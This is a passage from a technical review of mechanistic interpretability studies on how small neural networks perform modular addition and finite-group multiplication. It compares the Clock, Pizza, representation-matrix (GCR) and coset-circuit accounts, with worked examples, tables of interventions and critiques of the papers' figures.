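*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues in Appendix E that the two metrics only detect whether neurons have different phases for a and b. That would put adding networks and side-by-side networks at opposite extremes. An ordinary transformer's position between them depends on how far its neurons' phases move apart and how well its frequencies complement each other. The formula for a simple neuron broadly supports this explanation, because unequal phases remove the dependence on a − b.

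It doesn't explain Model B, though. At frequency 21 that network's inputs form a disc, so its phases are nearly equal, and by this argument it should score like Model A. The appendix does not analyze the two original networks' scores, and at least two explanations are possible. Model B may strengthen opposite pairs through a signal at twice the main frequency, as Yip and colleagues found in constant-attention networks whose outputs looked like a Clock's, or attention may supply the full angle directly, as in the calculation above.

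A further difficulty is that the disc describes only the neurons' values on the 3,481 actual pairs. Two networks can agree on all of those values and still have different gradients. In an ordinary transformer, for example, a small change to an embedding also changes the attention weights.

The appendix's statistics do not support its summary that the transformers are "far from vector addition, and very close to each other under all ...". On gradient symmetricity, the distance between the two kinds of transformer is 0.78, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. The distance between the ordinary-attention transformer and the plain adding network is only slightly larger, at 0.97. "Far from vector addition" also contradicts the main text, whose headline result is that the two transformers and the plain adding network are nearly the same and all form the vector-addition disc.

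Part of the contradiction may arise because the constant-attention transformer carries the embedding of b around the attention step, and so treats a and b slightly differently. This small imbalance would barely change the disc, but it would still show up in a sensitive comparison with a network that adds the two embeddings exactly.

### When two procedures count as one algorithm

Even if all the measurements were settled, it would still be unclear whether a shared template makes the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of a point before moving further out. Breadth-first search can be written with different data structures and remain the same algorithm. In the same way, they write, "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features that the template needs. They concede that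 the circuits differ, but make their claim at a level where the difference doesn't count.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also relates its template to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physical machinery carries this out. It puts the template at the top level, that of the problem, whereas Zhong and colleagues were arguing about the middle one. On that reading, the two papers don't contradict each other, and the word "algorithm" in the title *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* means something different from the same word in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

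Computer scientists have not found a neutral way to decide when two programs run the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that an algorithm can't be defined as a class of equivalent programs, because no suitable notion of equivalence exists. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the decision subjective. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm. By the second standard, every network that adds correctly runs the same algorithm. Programs can also share a template without being considered the same algorithm. Quicksort and mergesort both split a list, sort the parts and combine them, but they are considered different algorithms, partly because they slow down on different inputs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* describes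 the approximate theorem as a "divide-and-conquer algorithm", which is the template that quicksort and mergesort share.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The answer depends on the chosen level of detail. A coarser interpretation has more implementations, and at the limit any network with the right outputs implements it. They also built a score that compares networks' internal representations and tested it on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers form a permutation. Four of their six procedures sort the numbers and two count them. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so by this measure sameness is a matter of degree. They did not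 test modular addition, but the Clock and the Pizza could well be related in the way that two of the sorting procedures are.

The distinction between Clock and Pizza helps predict how networks behave. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A to a single circle, it failed at particular values of a − b, and Model B did not. Someone who knew only that both networks follow the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem could not have predicted this. The shared template supports other predictions, about how many frequencies a network needs and why some embeddings look like loops, and those have also held up.

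*Attacking the Representation Manifold* describes a network as mapping a torus onto a circle, and uses this description to predict which small changes to the embeddings will fool the network. It finds that efficient attacks target the frequencies the network uses. This result supports the description but doesn't favor Clock or Pizza, because both map a torus onto a circle.

Researchers outside the group have not all adopted the new view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* says the Clock and the Pizza showed that the task has several solutions and that the approximate theorem unified them, but does not explain how these two claims fit together. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, published in October 2026, still describes the standard transformer as a Clock whose attention and ReLU layers combine the angles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* cannot serve as a check on the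 new view, because its networks use the same input weights for both numbers, which forces the two input phases to be equal.

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between the two kinds of attention. The weights of Models A and B are public, and the decisive experiment would be small. One could remove every term that depends on a product of a and b from Model B's first-layer inputs, keep the rest of the network unchanged, and check whether its outputs begin to vary with a − b as Model A's do.

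## Group multiplication read as matrix multiplication of representations

The Clock and Pizza accounts both depend on circles, which suit addition but not a group like S5, where the order of multiplication matters. To find an account that covers every finite group, Chughtai and colleagues treated the Clock's sines and cosines as entries of matrices. This gave them the GCR algorithm, which they used to test the universality hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms.

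### From matrices to a score

For an irrep ρ of dimension d, the algorithm has three steps.

1. The embedding tables turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output matrix holds ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate answer c and gives c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) as its score. This is the character of abc⁻¹.

Step 3 is easy for a network because the trace of a product is a sum of products of entries, and the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights. Only step 2 requires the network to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

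A character peaks at the identity because one can always choose the matrices of ρ to be rotations and reflections, whose entries never exceed 1. The trace is therefore at most d, and it equals d only when every diagonal entry is 1, which makes the matrix the identity. If ρ is faithful, meaning it gives different elements different matrices, ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix only when c = ab. The sign irrep isn't faithful, so half the elements c share the highest score.

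If a = r and b = s in S3, the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle, the correct answer is rs. The table lists each candidate's score.

| Candidate c | e | r | r² | s | rs | r²s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle irrep | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sign irrep | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The triangle irrep alone is enough to identify the answer, with a margin of 2. The sign irrep does not distinguish the three flips, but adding it raises the margin to 3. Combining several irreps can increase the margin, as combining several frequencies does in the Clock.

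The Clock is GCR applied to a cyclic group, where the matrices are the rotations at each frequency. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the Clock's identities for cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), and the trace in step 3 is 2cos w(a+b−c).

### The evidence from one S5 network

Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm on one of their 128-neuron S5 networks. They offered four lines of evidence.

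The first line of evidence comes from the outputs. Across all 1,728,000 combinations of a, b and c, the logits had a correlation of 0.509 with the character of abc⁻¹ in the sign irrep, 0.767 with its character in the standard irrep, and zero with its characters in the other nontrivial irreps. Because the characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations add up, and the two characters together explain 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits.

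This regularity is striking, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. The character of the standard irrep at a permutation is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. At abc⁻¹, this is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network could therefore produce the same logits by counting these matches, without forming a matrix.

The second line of evidence comes from the weights. Each of the two embedding tables, combined with the weights that lead into the neurons, could have rank 120 but has rank 17, with 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices and one for the sign. The standard irrep accounts for 93.0 percent of each table and the sign irrep for 6.95 percent. In the output matrix the shares are 84.5 and 9.58 percent, with 5.96 percent outside both. This establishes irrep sparsity, but weights can be mixtures of matrix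 entries without the network using them as part of a matrix. An appendix contains a hint of another reading. When Chughtai and colleagues plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, the clusters matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They were unsure whether this meant anything, because t-SNE's layouts are partly random.

The third line of evidence comes from activations. Seven neurons respond only to the sign irrep, 119 only to the standard irrep, and two never fire. From the neurons' outputs, Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) for the standard irrep with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This small error is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had first projected the outputs onto combinations of the 16 entries of ρ(ab), so the recovery had to be exact if all 16 were present.

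The presence of the entries of ρ(ab) in the neurons' outputs also follows largely from the first line of evidence. The logits are a linear mixture of those outputs. If the logits contain the character of abc⁻¹, multiplying the logit of each c by an entry of ρ(c) and adding up all 120 results gives the same entry of ρ(ab) times a constant. This works for any network with such logits, however its neurons compute them.

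For the fourth line of evidence, they removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss. Giving each of the 120 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.79.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sign part of ρ(ab) from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard part of ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |
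| Keep only the part of the output matrix outside the two irreps | 4.80 |

Removing the sign irrep does little damage because the standard irrep alone can identify the product. The wrong answers that the standard irrep scores highest differ from ab by one swap, so they match ab on three objects and score 2, while ab scores 4. A swap also reverses the sign, so the sign irrep lowers the scores of these answers.

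The interventions show that the network's answers depend on ρ(ab) and on nothing else in the neurons' outputs. They do not show how the neurons compute ρ(ab) from a and b, which is the step that makes GCR a matrix algorithm. Stander and colleagues later reported that they could not replicate the evidence that the network stores matrices or that it multiplies them, except for the sign irrep.

### Why ρ(ab) is only a tenth of the activity

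The entries of ρ(a) account for 39.6 percent of the variance in the standard neurons' outputs, those of ρ(b) for 37.1 percent, and those of ρ(ab) for only 11.3 percent, which looks low for a mechanism whose purpose is to compute ρ(ab). None of the three accounts for the remaining 12.1 percent.

The figure measures how much of the neurons' activity has the form ρ(ab), and not how much of the network's work does. A ReLU passes on a good deal of its input unchanged, so its output always contains large terms in a alone and b alone. The sign neurons show this exactly. If x and y are each 1 or −1, then

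ReLU(x + y) = (1 + x + y + xy)/2.

The three varying terms have equal size, so the product xy accounts for one third of the variance, as Chughtai and colleagues measured. A network built from such neurons still always computes the sign of ab correctly.

For modular addition, one can compute these shares for an ideal simple neuron, ReLU(cos wa + cos wb). The terms in a and b get 37 percent each, cos w(a+b) gets 11 percent, and other waves get the rest. These shares are close to those of the standard neurons in S5. Since a ReLU produces about 11 percent from a plain sum of one cosine in a and one in b, the column is not evidence against GCR. It is not evidence for a dedicated multiplication mechanism either, because the neurons of a Pizza network, which only average their inputs, would score the same.

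### The multiplication itself

For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues traced the multiplication through individual neurons. Four kinds of neuron compute ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x − y), ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(−x + y), where x and y are the signs of a and b. The first two add up to |x + y| and the last two to |x − y|. The difference |x + y| − |x − y| equals 2xy. (The paper prints this as a sum of all four, which would be constant, but its description of the output weights has the minus sign in the right place.)

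Chughtai and colleagues did not do the same for the 119 standard neurons, and they write that, in general, "interpreting the matrix multiplication operation is challenging". They suggest a formula that gives the exact product of two entries when each is 0, 1 or −1, using four ReLU neurons with a bias of −1. The network can't be using it in that form, because its hidden layer has no biases and too few neurons. A product of two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of entries, so the formula would need 256 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues guess that networks use a method with fewer multiplications, such as Strassen's, but its 49 multiplications would still need 196 neurons. Wu and colleagues therefore say the account leaves the ReLU computations "as a black box".

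### Seven groups and two kinds of universality

Chughtai and colleagues repeated their measurements on seven groups, using four plain networks and four transformers for each. Besides the groups already mentioned, they used the dihedral groups D59 and D61, each consisting of the rotations and flips of a regular polygon. The table gives the range over the eight networks for each group.

| Group | Elements | Variance of logits explained by characters | Share of ρ(ab) in the neurons |
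|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 113 | 93–98% | 12–18% |
| C118 | 118 | 97–99% | 13–20% |
| D59 | 118 | 46–68% | 10–13% |
| D61 | 122 | 41–59% | 11–13% |
| S5 | 120 | 39–85% | 8–13% |
| S6 | 720 | 35–66% | 8–10% |
| A5 | 60 | 25–63% | 6–12% |

The characters explain nearly all of the logits for cyclic groups but often only about half for the others. The highest figure for a noncyclic network was 84.8 percent, in the main example. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLU, which creates by-products that the output matrix can't fully separate from ρ(ab). Their interventions mostly support this. When they kept only the ρ(ab) terms in the plain S5 networks, the average loss fell from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the unexplained half was not needed for the right answers. There were exceptions, such as one C118 transformer in which the same change raised the loss from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to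 1.01. Even where the by-products are harmless, they result from the network's actual mechanism, and GCR does not predict them.

"A Toy Model of Universality" uses these results to distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share underlying principles but differ, somewhat arbitrarily, in the details. The paper concludes that the evidence favours the weak version, because every network seemed to run GCR but the irreps varied between networks.

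In the 50 S5 networks that differed only in initialization, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often, the other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and the six-dimensional one never. Networks most often learned two irreps. Most learned the sign irrep early, and one learned a five-dimensional irrep so late that its test loss dropped in two separate steps. Transformers used fewer irreps than plain networks despite having more parameters. On C113, for example, they used three or four frequencies, compared with ten to fifteen in plain networks.

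Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer low-dimensional irreps, but found only a loose tendency. Networks also preferred the standard irrep to its product with the sign irrep, although both are four-dimensional and the product has a larger margin (3 versus 2). Wu and colleagues later explained this preference by the number of neurons each irrep needs.

The tests behind the case for weak universality show that all these networks store a few irreps and that ρ(ab) appears after the ReLU. They don't address whether the networks compute ρ(ab) in the same way.

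### What training should produce

Another approach is to ask which weights training should favour before looking at any trained network. This requires a network simple enough to analyze exactly. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used one hidden layer in which each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU, and wrote down weights that solve modular addition without any training. Each neuron has the two cosine inputs of a simple neuron, with random phases φ and ψ, and an output wave of phase φ + ψ, the rule that later researchers measured in ReLU networks. Squaring the input gives waves in 2a, 2b, a − b and a + b. Multiplying the a + b wave by the output weight gives a term cos w(a+b−c) in which the phases cancel. The other terms keep random phases, so they average out over many neurons.

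Gromov found that networks trained on addition mod 97 approximately follow this phase rule, and that they need fewer neurons than networks with his random phases because training tunes the phases to cancel better. His networks grokked under plain gradient descent without regularization, unlike those of Nanda and colleagues.

The construction shows that periodic weights are enough, but it doesn't explain why training finds them when other weights also work. For example, a network with two neurons for each pair of inputs can memorize the whole table with weights that spread over all frequencies. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain the preference for periodic weights by the margin. Among weights of a fixed total size, they look for those that maximize the smallest margin over all inputs. An earlier theorem links this maximum to training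 by showing that the weights that minimize the regularized loss approach it as regularization becomes vanishingly weak.

For addition mod a prime p, they show that a neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies. Each term multiplies the neuron's strengths at that frequency in its weights for a, b and c. Because three factors multiply, the best neuron uses a single frequency. If a neuron splits its squared weight evenly between two frequencies, each product falls to 0.354 of the single-frequency value, and the two add up to only 0.71. The best neuron's weights are cosines that follow Gromov's phase rule.

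The same reasoning works for other groups, with irreps in place of frequencies. Morwani and colleagues prove that in a network with the largest possible margin, every neuron uses a single irrep and every nontrivial irrep appears in some neuron. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The neurons square their inputs and have no biases.
- The training data include every pair.
- The penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, where ordinary weight decay adds up squares.
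- The layer is wide enough, which for S5 means at least 1,190 neurons.
- The group's irreps are real and its characters satisfy an inequality. This holds for permutations of up to five objects, and for other groups only some of the irreps may appear.

The experiments match the theorem where its assumptions hold. In a squaring network trained on addition mod 71, each neuron's input weights had almost all of their power at one frequency. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the share was around 90 percent. A squaring network with 2,000 neurons, trained on S5, approached the predicted margin.

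The S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues typically had two irreps, whereas the theorem would require six. Those networks had only 128 neurons, used ReLUs and were trained with a different penalty, so they don't refute the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain which irreps they learned. Their separate embedding tables may also matter, since Chughtai and colleagues suspect that multiplying two weight matrices in a row favours low-rank solutions, and thus few irreps. That would fit the finding of McCracken and colleagues that networks without an embedding table use nearly all frequencies.

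Two newer papers study the training process rather than the trained network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that a form of gradient descent, started at random, almost surely drives each neuron to a single irrep. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that squaring networks learn a group's irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group elements.

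### Irreps without matrices

The margin argument is good evidence that irreps don't appear in the weights by chance, but it doesn't show that networks multiply matrices. It determines what the outputs must be. In a network with the largest margin on S5, every wrong answer gets the same logit, and the right answer's logit is higher by the same amount for every pair of inputs. The S3 table shows how irreps produce this pattern. Twice the triangle row plus the sign row gives 5 for rs and −1 for every other candidate.

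Morwani and colleagues show that the maximum is attainable by building a network that multiplies matrices entry by entry. It uses 2d³ neurons for an irrep of dimension d, or 128 for the standard irrep of S5. Their conditions also allow other networks, because each neuron only has to use one number from ρ(a) and one from ρ(b), and these numbers can be chosen in different ways.

For example, suppose a neuron's weight for a depends only on whether a sends object j to place i, its weight for b only on whether b sends object k to place j, and its output weight for c only on whether c sends object k to place i. With suitable constants, these weights come entirely from the standard irrep. There are 125 choices of i, j and k, and using two neurons for each cancels the unwanted squares. The 250 neurons add up to the same character as the matrix construction and meet the same conditions for the largest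 margin. One can describe this network as multiplying matrices, or as following each object through b and then through a.

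## Group multiplication read as tests of coset membership

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task as Chughtai and colleagues, and concluded that it tracks where permutations send objects instead of multiplying matrices. In their account, each neuron tests one fact about the product, such as whether ab sends object 1 to place 5. The network's answer is the only permutation consistent with all these facts. They call the neurons that carry out one such test a coset circuit, because the permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset.

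They copied the earlier setup for S5 and also trained wider networks, with 1,024 and 4,096 neurons, as well as networks on S6. They reproduced almost all of the earlier measurements, so the two teams disagree mainly about what those measurements mean.

### The sign neuron

The simplest coset circuit tests whether the product is an even or an odd permutation. The even permutations form the subgroup A5, and the odd ones are its other coset. One of the neurons that Stander and colleagues describe receives −x from the left input if a is even and +x if a is odd. From the right input it receives +x if b is even and −x if b is odd. There are three cases:

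- If a and b are both even or both odd, the two values cancel and the neuron receives 0. The product is even.
- If a is odd and b is even, the neuron receives 2x and fires. The product is odd.
- If a is even and b is odd, the neuron receives −2x, and the ReLU turns this into 0. The product is odd, but the neuron is silent.

When this neuron fires, the product is always odd. When it does not fire, the product is even in two cases out of three. A second neuron with all its signs reversed fires in the remaining cases, where the product is odd, so the two neurons together determine whether the product is odd or even.

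This neuron fits both accounts, because the number +1 or −1 is both a label for a coset of A5 and the 1 × 1 matrix of the sign irrep. Stander and colleagues accept that the network multiplies in this one case.

Because A5 is a normal subgroup of S5, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. For subgroups of S5 that are not normal, a network needs a different way to combine information about a and b.

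### A neuron that tests whether 1 goes to 5

Let H1 be the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place, and H5 the 24 that leave object 5 in place. Each is a copy of S4, and swapping the labels 1 and 5 turns one into the other. Subgroups related in this way are called conjugate.

Stander and colleagues found neurons whose left input depends only on which right coset of H5 contains a, that is, on which object a sends to place 5. The right input depends only on which left coset of H1 contains b, that is, on where b sends object 1. Each input therefore takes five values, one per coset, and the right values are the left values with the opposite sign.

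The table shows an example with made-up values of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 on the left. Each entry is the sum the neuron receives.

| | b sends 1 to 1 (−2) | to 2 (−1) | to 3 (0) | to 4 (1) | to 5 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 5 (2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a sends 2 to 5 (1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a sends 3 to 5 (0) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a sends 4 to 5 (−1) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
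| a sends 5 to 5 (−2) | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose b, which acts first, sends 1 to 3, and a sends 3 to 5. Then ab sends 1 to 5, and the neuron receives 0. If b instead sends 1 to 4 and a still sends 3 to 5, then ab must send 1 somewhere other than 5, and the neuron receives 1 and fires. In general, the sum is zero exactly when b sends 1 to the position that a sends to 5, which means that ab sends 1 to 5. The argument requires the five left values to be different.

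Each of the 25 combinations covers 576 pairs of inputs. When the two cosets match, the product lies in the coset of 24 permutations that send 1 to 5. When they don't match, the product can be any of the other 96 permutations, so a mismatch only rules out that the product sends 1 to 5.

The neuron in the example fires for 10 of the 25 combinations. It is silent for the five in which 1 goes to 5, but also for ten of the other 20. Using several neurons for each test compensates for these misses. Stander and colleagues found between one and fifteen neurons per test, with a median of about four. If four neurons each independently missed half of the "no" cases, all four would miss one "no" case in sixteen, which is too many for a network that is almost always right. Two neurons with opposite signs would miss none, so the neurons of one test probably complement each other better than chance.

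(The mismatch in their coset labels, noted earlier, depends on how one reads a list such as (4 1 2 3). If it means that object 4 ends up in place 1, their labels agree with the ones here. If it means that object 1 goes to place 4, the left and right labels trade places. Their main text also calls the coset in this example H1τ, where τ swaps 1 and 5. It should be τH1, as in the caption of their table, because H1τ contains the permutations that send 5 to 1.)

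### From 25 tests to one permutation

There is one such test for each pair of object and place, 25 in all. For any product, five tests should be silent and the other twenty should fire. If ab reverses the order of the five objects, the silent tests are 1 to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 3, 4 to 2 and 5 to 1. No other permutation has the same five silent tests, so these five identify the product.

The output matrix adds the effects of the tests. When the test for "1 goes to 5" fires, the output weights lower the logits of the 24 answers that send 1 to 5 and raise the others. Suppose each firing test lowers the logits of the answers in its coset by one unit. The logit of a candidate c then drops by one unit for every object that c and ab send to different places. The right answer's logit doesn't drop, and the logits of the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, drop by 2 units.

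The logit of c is therefore the number of objects on which c and ab agree, minus 5. This differs from the character of the standard irrep at abc⁻¹ only by a constant, so the logits of a network that counts shared cosets correlate perfectly with the character. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version for other subgroups.

### How the cosets came to light

Stander and colleagues began with the Fourier transform for groups, as Chughtai and colleagues had, and found neurons that concentrated on single irreps, but they could not derive a mechanism from this. They later noticed a neuron that was nearly constant on each coset of F20, a subgroup with 20 elements. With the five objects numbered from 0 to 4, F20 consists of the maps that send x to mx + c mod 5, where m is not zero.

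They then defined a score for coset concentration. For a list of 120 numbers, such as a neuron's left inputs, it compares the variance inside the cosets of a subgroup with the variance of the whole list. A score of 0 means the list is constant on every coset. (Their formula adds up the variances of the cosets, but it has to average them for the score to stay between 0 and 1.) S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could compute the score for every subgroup and pick the lowest for each neuron.

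Some low scores mean little, because small subgroups tend to score lower by chance. A list of random numbers would score about 0.97 for a subgroup of 24 elements but only about 0.50 for a subgroup of two, and every list scores 0 for {e}. A low score is convincing for large subgroups such as H1 and F20, which are the ones in the worked examples.

They report that the overwhelming majority of neurons concentrate heavily on cosets, as Wu and colleagues also found.

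To test whether the network relies on these neurons, Stander and colleagues deleted neurons and measured accuracy. When they kept only the neurons with more than 90 percent of their weight on one irrep, accuracy stayed perfect over 24 runs on S6 and averaged 98.2 percent over 107 runs on S5. When they deleted only those neurons, accuracy fell to 4 percent on S6 and 8 percent on S5. They present this as evidence that the coset circuits are necessary and sufficient. But they selected the neurons by irrep, not by coset, so Chughtai and colleagues could cite the same result in favour of GCR.

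### The interventions

Stander and colleagues considered deletions too weak a test of the mechanism, so they made targeted changes to the network whose effects the coset account predicts. The table gives averages over 128 S5 networks of different sizes. The last column gives the results expected from a network that multiplies representation matrices.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss | Expected from matrix multiplication |
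|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9999 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Swap the two embedding tables | 0.01 | 4.76 | Failure, unless both tables store matrices in the same form |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 1 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | No change |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0 | 22.39 | Right answer gets the lowest score |
| Reverse the right sign only | 0 | 22.36 | Right answer gets the lowest score |
| Add noise centred on 0, size 0.1 | 0.9999 | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | No specific prediction |
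| Add noise centred on 0, size 1 | 0.978 | 0.0017 | No specific prediction |
| Add noise centred on 1, size 1 | 0.88 | 0.029 | No specific prediction |
| Add noise centred on −1, size 1 | 0.98 | 0.0021 | No specific prediction |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 1 | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | Depends on how the neurons multiply |

The sign tests don't favor the coset account over GCR, because both predict all three results. In the coset account, the left and right values must cancel for matching cosets, so reversing both signs preserves the cancellation and reversing only one destroys it. In GCR, the product of the two matrices is still ρ(ab) if both change sign. If only one does, the product is −ρ(ab), and the right answer drops from the highest score to the lowest.

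Stander and colleagues swapped the embedding tables to show that the left table holds right cosets and the right table holds left cosets. If the swap had simply exchanged the two inputs, the network would have computed ba and been right for the 5.8 percent of pairs where ab = ba. Its accuracy was 1 percent, and its loss of 4.76 was close to the 4.79 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. This suggests that the next layer could extract little usable information from the swapped tables. The result is also consistent with GCR, because two separate tables need not store their matrices along the same directions.

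Noise that raises the neurons' inputs does more damage than noise that lowers them. Stander and colleagues take this as a sign that zero is the threshold for coset membership, since a small increase can activate an inactive neuron. A simpler explanation is that a ReLU passes noise on only when the neuron is active. Raising the inputs activates more neurons, so more noise gets through, whatever the neurons compute.

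That leaves the absolute value, which Stander and colleagues call "a very strange property that GCR does not predict". In their account, it repairs the weakness of single neurons. A neuron with the absolute value in place of the ReLU fires for all 20 combinations of unmatched cosets instead of 10. (The text describes the new loss as half the old one, but by the table it is about five million times smaller.)

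The result follows almost entirely from an earlier row of the table, where reversing both signs left the loss unchanged. Since ReLU(−p) = ReLU(p) − p for any input p, the −p terms must cancel when the output matrix adds up the neurons. Because |p| = 2·ReLU(p) − p, the absolute value then doubles the neurons' contribution to the logits, which roughly squares a loss this small. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is 3.9 × 10⁻¹². If ten wrong answers tie for second place, as the ten permutations one swap away would under the standard irrep alone, the loss is ten times lower, at 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. The close agreement with the measured 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ is partly luck, because the figures are averages over different networks, but doubling would produce a drop of this size.

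A network that multiplies could show the same effect. The sign neurons Chughtai and colleagues traced already work in pairs to compute absolute values, so replacing their ReLUs with absolute values would also double the output. GCR did not predict this result because it left the multiplication unexplained, but the result doesn't count against it.

So none of the interventions distinguishes the two accounts. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion experimentally, after the same interventions gave similar results on a network that the coset account cannot describe.

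### The case against GCR

Stander and colleagues answer each of the four lines of evidence for GCR in an appendix. They accept that logits correlate with characters, but attribute this to the counting of shared cosets. They also accept that the components identified by Chughtai and colleagues are essential to performance. Both findings are consistent with either account.

They dispute the other two, which concern the stored matrices and their multiplication, for every irrep except the sign. They found that the weights concentrate on a few irreps, but they attribute this to the cosets. A list that is constant on the cosets of H1 contains only the trivial and standard irreps, so its Fourier transform would show the standard irrep whether or not the network uses matrices.

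GCR has a good reply here. Write P(a) for the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of a, from which the standard irrep comes. Its entry in row 5, column j is 1 if a sends j to 5. By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices, the entry of P(a)P(b) in row 5, column 1 is

Σⱼ [a sends j to 5] · [b sends 1 to j],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The sum is 1 exactly when ab sends 1 to 5, which is the question that the neuron in the example tests. The 25 coset tests therefore correspond to the 25 entries of P(ab). So a network of coset circuits does compute ρ(ab), as GCR says, and its tables contain the information in ρ(a) and ρ(b).

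Even with this reply, the suggestion that the neurons multiply individual entries fails. A coset neuron does one subtraction in place of five multiplications and checks whether the result is zero. This different mechanism also avoids a problem with GCR, which needed more neurons than the network had.

Stander and colleagues then list evidence that they say only cosets explain. The most important is coset concentration. A list built from the standard irrep is a mixture of 16 matrix entries, so it has 16 adjustable numbers, but only four if it must also be constant on the right cosets of H5. GCR does not explain why nearly every neuron should satisfy such a strict condition. This evidence comes from the weights alone, and I expect it to persuade more readers than the interventions, because a network that used arbitrary mixtures of matrix entries would not show coset concentration.

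The output weights of neurons that test the same coset are almost 100 percent correlated, while those of neurons that share an irrep but test different cosets have correlations between 0 and 50 percent. GCR groups neurons by irrep, so it does not predict this finer division.

Stander and colleagues argue that irreps and circuits cannot correspond one to one, because a group has far more subgroups than irreps. Their table gives 30 subgroups and 11 irreps for S5, but the correct numbers are 156 and 7, which make the contrast larger. The argument also creates a problem for their own account. Apart from {e} and S5 itself, S5 has 17 kinds of subgroup up to conjugacy, and for each they computed which nontrivial irreps appear in the subgroup's indicator function. Only S4, F20 and A5 gave a single irrep. If networks simply looked for useful cosets, one would expect many neurons to mix irreps, but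 they rarely do.

Wu and colleagues add that even a membership list for S4 contains both the trivial and the standard irrep, whereas the neurons contain only the standard one. Weight decay may explain why the trivial irrep is missing. Adding a constant to all the left values and subtracting it from all the right values leaves every sum unchanged, and the weights are smallest when the five values average to zero. Why neurons tend to contain a single irrep needs another explanation, such as the training result in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*.

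*How a network learns a finite group* reports an experiment meant to decide between the two accounts. It compares a dihedral and a dicyclic group, each with 104 elements, that have identical characters but different subgroups. The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of two elements, and the dicyclic group has one. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal signals could often tell which coset of a normal subgroup contained the product. In 105 matched pairs of runs, classifiers given only the four or five irreps that the network used did at least as well. The experiment covers only normal subgroups, so it doesn't test neurons like the one for H1 and H5. Those neurons also lie within single irreps, so a network made entirely of them would probably have given the same result.

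### Gaps in the coset account

Wu and colleagues object that the coset account does not fully determine what the neurons compute. Many choices of five left values give a sum of zero for matching cosets, but some work badly. If two of the values are nearly equal, the neuron also receives almost zero for some pairs whose cosets don't match, so it can't distinguish them from matching pairs. The account doesn't explain how training avoids such choices.

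The output weights are just as loosely specified. The account requires only that they be lower for answers inside the coset than for answers outside it, which leaves the weights for the other 96 answers largely unconstrained. It also omits the bias.

Wu and colleagues worked out a stricter version that guarantees perfect accuracy. The output weights of each neuron must be equal for all answers outside its coset, and the bias must be zero. For every product outside a coset, at least one neuron that tests that coset must fire. Together, the tests must single out every element of the group. The trained networks get almost every product right but are far from meeting these conditions.

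## An account that joins representations and cosets, tested by proofs of accuracy

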